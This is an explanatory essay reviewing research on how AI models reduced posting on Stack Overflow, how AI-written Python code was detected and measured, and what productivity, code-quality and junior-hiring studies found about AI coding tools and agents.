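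The most detailed evidence comes from *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which covers the three years after ChatGPT's release and uses an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about a third to 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in topics that already had plenty of material on the site. Across 30 programming languages, the shift towards harder questions was larger for the more common ones. This supports the earlier finding that people left first where ChatGPT had the most training data.

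These are shares of a shrinking total. The whole site received about 96 per cent fewer questions in December 2025 than in November 2022. If Python followed the same path, the number of advanced questions fell by more than 80 per cent. So the PNAS Nexus team was right that ChatGPT would displace more than beginners' questions, but the votes it used did not show the large difference in how quickly easy and hard questions disappeared.

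The studies also differ on new users, partly because they define them differently. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after the release, which suggests that newcomers were leaving. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* also reports stronger effects among inexperienced users and fewer new arrivals. The PNAS Nexus study estimates a decline of only 8 per cent for first-time posters. However, someone with five posts on a month-old account is new by Burtch's measure but belongs to a group whose posting fell by 22 per cent in the PNAS Nexus study. The evidence for a loss of newcomers is therefore stronger than the 8 per cent figure suggests.

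Experts have pulled back as well. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an increasing rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found that regular users who had mostly answered questions before ChatGPT answered fewer afterward. Those who had mostly asked questions now asked fewer and answered more, but their answers looked more like ChatGPT's and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

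### Under a thousand questions a month

Stack Overflow received 969 new questions in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in November 2022 and 207,169 at its peak in March 2014. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports these figures from the site's public database. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted. The true fall is probably steeper, as PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) points out.

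Almost half of the fall in monthly questions from their peak came before ChatGPT. Many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. But the site took more than eight years to lose the first 98,000 monthly questions and less than four to lose nearly all the rest. AI is the obvious explanation for the faster decline, although nobody has a good estimate of how much it contributed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped their analysis in May 2023 because better models, including some available in Russia and China, had made the comparison sites unsuitable.

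Far more people read Stack Overflow than post on it, and reading may not have fallen as much as posting. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64 per cent of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and 16 per cent said they visited more often to check the sources of AI answers.

### Will AI run out of training data?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues drew four warnings from their results. The first is that widespread use of current AI models could make future ones worse. Models are trained on public text that people write, and people write less of it if they ask models instead of each other. Text written by AI seems to be a poor replacement. The team compares training on it to "making a photocopy of a photocopy".

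AI models have become much better at programming since 2024, even though new questions on Stack Overflow have fallen from an average of about 33,000 a month that year to under 1,000. One reason may be that the old posts, some 24 million questions and 36 million answers, are still available. Code is also unusual because a computer can run it and check the result, so developers can train a model on its own solutions without human answers to copy.

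It is hard to tell how much current models still depend on Stack Overflow. Some earlier developers disclosed their training data, and Han and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA and models built on a public collection called The Pile were trained on posts from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Leading companies have since stopped publishing such details. OpenAI signed a partnership with Stack Overflow in 2024, which suggests that it still valued the data. In October 2026 a Stack Overflow executive responded to reports of the site's death by writing that companies use its content to train and improve models (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). Stack Overflow sells this data, so it has an interest in making this claim, and the value of its archive does not show that models need new posts.

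The warning is more plausible for new tools. The archive contains nothing about software that did not exist when people wrote it, and Cornelißen calls it an open question whether models can learn enough from code and documentation alone. A good test would compare how well models handle tools released before and after public discussion declined.

Some of the remaining public text comes from AI. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT five days after its release, and many related sites announced similar rules. But Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, found that the use of words typical of language models rose about 14 per cent above its earlier trend on 170 other Stack Exchange sites. A company that wants to train on human writing can no longer assume that a person wrote a recent forum answer.

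### Private answers

The team's second warning was that competition could suffer, because OpenAI owns the conversations people have with ChatGPT and can use them to improve its models, while rivals have less public data to learn from. OpenAI's early lead has not kept rivals out of programming. By 2026, respondents to Stack Overflow's survey used Anthropic's models about as much as OpenAI's, and Google's much less. But all three companies now have private conversations that a newcomer would lack, so a small group of firms may share the advantage that OpenAI first had alone.

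The third warning, about the loss of public knowledge, applies whatever happens to AI. In INET Oxford's *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow*, Wachs called the site "an immensely valuable knowledge database accessible to anyone with an internet connection". A ChatGPT answer helps only the person who asked, and nobody else can correct it or point out when it stops working. Programmers also lose a way to show employers what they know.

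There are signs of a similar change on GitHub. Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, followed about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025. In quarters when they produced more code, they also tended to review and discuss other people's work more, but this link weakened by about 44 per cent after mid-2022. It weakened most for activities that AI can easily replace, such as asking for help with errors. In a group of 237 developers, the weakening coincided with when each person said they had started using AI. The link would also weaken if AI raised developers' output while their public activity stayed the same, so this does not prove that they take part less.

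More public activity is not always better. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) reports that people proposed more code changes to 294 widely used projects after 2025, but maintainers accepted a smaller share of them.

The team also warns that relying on a few models could narrow what people look for. Models work best with popular tools and may steer programmers towards them, which would make it harder for a new language to catch on. The growing share of unusual topics on Stack Overflow since 2022 is only weak evidence against this warning, because people may be taking their questions about popular tools to AI instead. Testing the warning would require data on what people ask AI and which tools they then choose.

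In October 2024, Wachs argued in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Knowledge Sharing* that people should keep contributing to sites like Stack Overflow, both to preserve open knowledge and to improve future AI. He called language models valuable tools and did not object to people using them, but he did not say how to keep people posting when asking a model privately is faster.

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose that an AI company send a forum questions that its model could not answer well, and that the forum choose which to publish. The company would get expert answers and the forum would get interesting questions, and neither would pay the other. In simulations with real Stack Exchange questions, each side got roughly half to two thirds of the benefit it could have had if both had shared all their information. The simulations measured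 the forum's benefit by how many people viewed a question, so they don't show whether volunteers would write answers for an AI company without pay.

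## Who uses AI to write code and who gains from it

The fall in posting on Stack Overflow suggests that many programmers had turned to AI, but it does not show how much of their code AI was writing or whether they got more done. Simone Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues studied both questions in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in January 2026. Daniotti developed the main method, and the study formed part of his doctorate, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Wachs helped collect and analyse the data and drafted the paper with Frank Neffke, who leads the Transforming Economies group at the Complexity Science Hub. The fourth author, Xiangnan Feng, also works there.

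Surveys are an unreliable measure of AI use because some people hide it at work. Experiments usually record who had access to a tool, not how much they used it. The team instead looked for signs of AI in the code.

### Detecting AI-written code

The team worked with Python functions, self-contained blocks of code that each do one job. It needed human-written and AI-written functions that did the same jobs. Most of the human-written ones came from GitHub in 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. The team added some from later test collections because programming styles change.

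To make the AI examples, the team had one language model describe each human-written function in English, including its inputs and outputs. A second model then wrote a new function from that description. If the original removed repeated names from a list, for instance, the second model would receive only a description of a function that takes a list and returns it without repeats. This gave the team pairs of functions that did the same thing, one written by a person and the other by AI.

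The team then trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions from human-written ones. GraphCodeBERT, an existing model, turns each function into a long list of numbers that reflects its wording, comments and the way data move through it. The classifier learns which patterns are typical of AI and gives each function a score.

On functions it had not seen in training, the classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.96. This means it would score a randomly chosen AI-written function higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

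The classifier still makes mistakes, so the share of functions it flags is not the share that AI wrote. The June 2025 preprint of the paper, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), gives a correction:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{d - f}{t - f}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the estimated share of AI-written functions, $d$ is the share of all functions the classifier flags, $t$ is the share of AI-written functions it correctly flags, and $f$ is the share of human-written functions it wrongly flags. Suppose the classifier flags 90 per cent of AI-written functions, 10 per cent of human-written ones, and 34 per cent of a new sample. The estimate is (34 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 30 per cent.

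The correction works only if the error rates from the test data also hold for everyday code. If the false alarm rate in the example were 15 per cent, the true share would be 25 per cent. Everyday code could well be harder to classify, since programmers often edit what AI gives them. The team reports that the classifier also worked on code from newer models and from real conversations with AI, though somewhat less accurately. It is also reassuring that the estimated share was about zero in 2020 and jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot (a tool that suggests code as people type), ChatGPT and GPT-4.

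### Who uses it

The sample contains 100,097 developers in the United States and about 60,000 in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. They made about 31 million commits to Python projects between 2019 and 2024. The team extracted 5 million functions from these commits.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, up from about 5 per cent in 2022. The figure was 23 to 24 per cent in Germany and France, and 20 per cent in India, which had started late and was catching up fast. Russia was at 15 per cent and China at 12.

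In the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, Wachs said that the American lead was no surprise, because the leading models come from the United States. Users in China and Russia had faced barriers from their own governments or from the companies that provide the models. He expected Chinese models such as DeepSeek to narrow the gap quickly. Access is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the study did not test it. The Chinese figure is the least certain, because many programmers in China use Gitee, a rival to GitHub.

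Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37 per cent of their code, compared with 27 per cent for the most experienced users. The team inferred gender from first names and found no difference between men and women, although most earlier studies had found one.

### Who gains

The team estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's commits in quarters when AI wrote more of their code with their commits in quarters when it wrote less. As in the Stack Overflow study, they used fixed effects.

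Going from no AI use to the American average of 29 per cent was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits per quarter. The increase was similar for commits that changed several files and for those that added new libraries, so it did not come only from trivial edits.

The team found a gain only for senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2 per cent, and no statistically significant effect for early-career developers. The team suggested that experienced programmers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but did not test this. Daniotti told the Complexity Science Hub that "beginners hardly benefit at all". This goes further than the evidence, because a real effect can be too small or variable to detect. The preprint had suggested that AI might narrow the gap between junior and senior programmers, because juniors used it more.

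Developers who used AI at the average rate also tried 2.7 per cent more new combinations of libraries, such as a charting library with a database library. This gain, too, was limited to experienced developers. The result changed little when the team counted only the 5,000 most common libraries, so AI does not seem to be just adding obscure ones. Wachs took this as a sign that AI "speeds up learning" and helps experienced programmers move into new kinds of software. But AI may have chosen the libraries, and a developer can use one without learning how it works.

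### What the extra code is worth

The team estimated the value of the extra commits from what the United States pays people to program. To calculate that pay, it combined wages in about 900 occupations with surveys of the tasks workers do. In the preprint, it used a language model to estimate how much of each task was programming. In the final paper, total pay for programming was $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year, and the extra commits were valued at 3.6 per cent of that, or $23 billion to $38 billion.

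| Estimate | Productivity gain | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | 2.4% | $9.6–14.4 billion |
| *Science* paper, main estimate | 3.6% | $23–38 billion |
| *Science* paper, gains in Python only | 3.6% | $4–6 billion |
| *Science* paper, gains from other experiments | 6.0–15.7% | $38–167 billion |

The low end of the main estimate more than doubled between the two versions. About half of the increase came from the larger productivity effect and half from a larger estimate of wages, which had been $400 billion to $600 billion in the preprint.

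The main estimate assumes that an extra commit is worth as much as an average one, that the price of code does not fall when there is more of it, and that AI use and its effects are the same in private code and other languages as in open source Python. To support the last assumption, the team points out that Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell AI coding tools, have reported similar rates of AI use.

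Daniotti and colleagues conclude that the value is most likely at least tens of billions of dollars, although it falls below that in their scenario where AI helps only with Python. That scenario is probably too pessimistic, but it shows how much of the estimate depends on code the team did not study.

### Cause and measurement error

Comparing developers with themselves over time does not account for changes in their circumstances. Someone who starts a new project may commit more often and also try new tools. Commits and AI use would then rise together even if AI saved no time. The preprint describes its design as "not optimized for identifying causal effects", but the abstract of the *Science* paper presents the extra output as a consequence of AI use.

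The preprint includes a partial check using data from before 2022, when most of the code the classifier flagged must have been false alarms. These false alarms did not significantly predict output, but the estimates were imprecise. For library combinations that were new to a developer, the effect of false alarms was about 60 per cent as large as the main estimate, so the check cannot rule out that classifier errors explain part of that result.

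Random errors have the opposite effect. In the preprint, the team estimated a developer's AI use at any given time from only eight functions. Even with a perfect classifier, a developer who used AI for 29 per cent of functions would have at most one AI-written function in a sample of eight about 28 per cent of the time, and four or more about 18 per cent of the time. This noise makes the measured relationship between AI use and output weaker than the real one.

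The estimated effects grew when the team used more functions per developer, so the team describes them as likely lower bounds. This reasoning deals well with random error, but not with the problem of new projects, which would make the estimates too high.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids the problem of new projects because researchers choose at random when people use AI. In the laboratory trials that Daniotti and colleagues cite in the preprint, programmers using AI finished assigned tasks 21 to 55 per cent faster.

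METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in well-known open source projects they regularly contributed to. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20 per cent.

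The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that AI increased the developers' total hours by 24 per cent. It also finds that, with a method suited to small samples, the confidence interval for the 19 per cent figure just includes zero. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large gain in this setting, but weaker evidence that AI slowed people down.

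METR's result may differ from the 6.2 per cent gain for senior developers on GitHub because METR's developers knew their projects very well. They may have needed less help than someone working on unfamiliar code. The two studies also measured different things. METR timed tasks, while the GitHub study counted commits, which developers can increase by working longer hours or saving changes more often.

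METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial completed tasks in 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits in 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warn that these figures probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

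METR has since run a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which everyone did the same task. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement between models, not the total benefit of using one.

Self-reports suggest even larger gains. Technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

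### Coding agents

The data in the *Science* paper end just before coding agents spread. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It proposes a step, such as editing a file or running a test, receives the result and continues until it marks the task complete. A programmer can give it a whole job instead of accepting suggestions line by line.

In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as instruction files and commits that name an agent as co-author. They estimate that 22 to 29 per cent of the projects had adopted agents by February 2026. These figures are not comparable to the 29 per cent of American functions in the *Science* paper, because a project can count as an adopter even if people write most of its code.

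Coding agents seem to increase commits far more than earlier AI tools did. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching each person who adopted a tool with someone similarly active a year earlier. Commits rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete code as people type, and by 180 per cent once developers had also adopted agents, including ones that work unsupervised.

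Even the 40 per cent is much higher than the estimate by Wachs and his co-authors, which would be only about 13 per cent if extended to a developer who used AI for all their code. Measurement error may have made their figure too low. The figures from Demirer and colleagues may be too high if people adopt tools when they are about to program more, although the team matched developers on past activity and found no such jump with non-AI tools.

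The two studies also differ on who gains. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active developers, while the *Science* paper found gains only for senior ones. Some highly experienced programmers rarely commit code, so both results could be right, but they make it harder to say that AI mainly helps people who are already productive.

### From commits to finished software

More commits do not necessarily mean more software. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30 per cent. More new apps also appeared in several online stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

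Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap inside companies. Using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, they compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised commits by 20 per cent and lines of code by 30 per cent. The number of completed tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent.

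At most companies, a colleague has to review new code before it goes into use, and this step appears to be the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. If this is typical, the value estimate in the *Science* paper is too high, since it treats every extra commit as useful. The team acknowledges that the time people take to finish a task is arguably a better measure than commits.

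The team also left code quality to future research, and the evidence since then is mixed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs and review times grew several times faster than individual output. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers on GitHub. After their projects started using AI agents, the developers tested their code somewhat more and wrote much longer descriptions of their changes. Reviews became quicker and less thorough, but this also happened in projects without agents, so agents may not be the cause.

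### Junior programmers' jobs

Firms may change whom they hire even if AI has not yet raised their output. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 firms that already used GitHub when the company version of Copilot launched in January 2023. Firms were more likely to buy Copilot when their GitHub contract came up for review. They had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so comparing firms with earlier and later reviews comes close to a natural experiment.

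Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review were hiring 29 per cent fewer technical workers per quarter a year later. They hired about 40 per cent fewer junior software engineers, while their hiring of experienced ones did not change. They did not lay off more people, and their total technical workforce stayed about the same size.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. This is consistent with the fall in hiring, because new hires are a small part of a large firm's workforce and hiring can drop sharply before the total changes much. Their estimate for engineers is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8 per cent. Raymond and Dillon caution that junior programmers whom large firms turn away may find work elsewhere. Their data end in June 2025, when agents were still new.

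The fall in junior hiring fits the finding that only senior developers gained from AI, but does not confirm it. Firms might also hire fewer juniors if AI made each one more productive, and Raymond and Dillon point out that novices often gain the most in experiments on single tasks.

Wachs told the Complexity Science Hub that the key question for businesses, policymakers and educators is how to make AI's benefits "accessible without reinforcing inequalities". Wider access would be an obvious start in countries where people cannot easily use the best models. It would probably do less for beginners in the United States, who already use AI more than their experienced colleagues. They may need more practice judging and correcting AI-written code, which is hard to get if fewer firms hire them.
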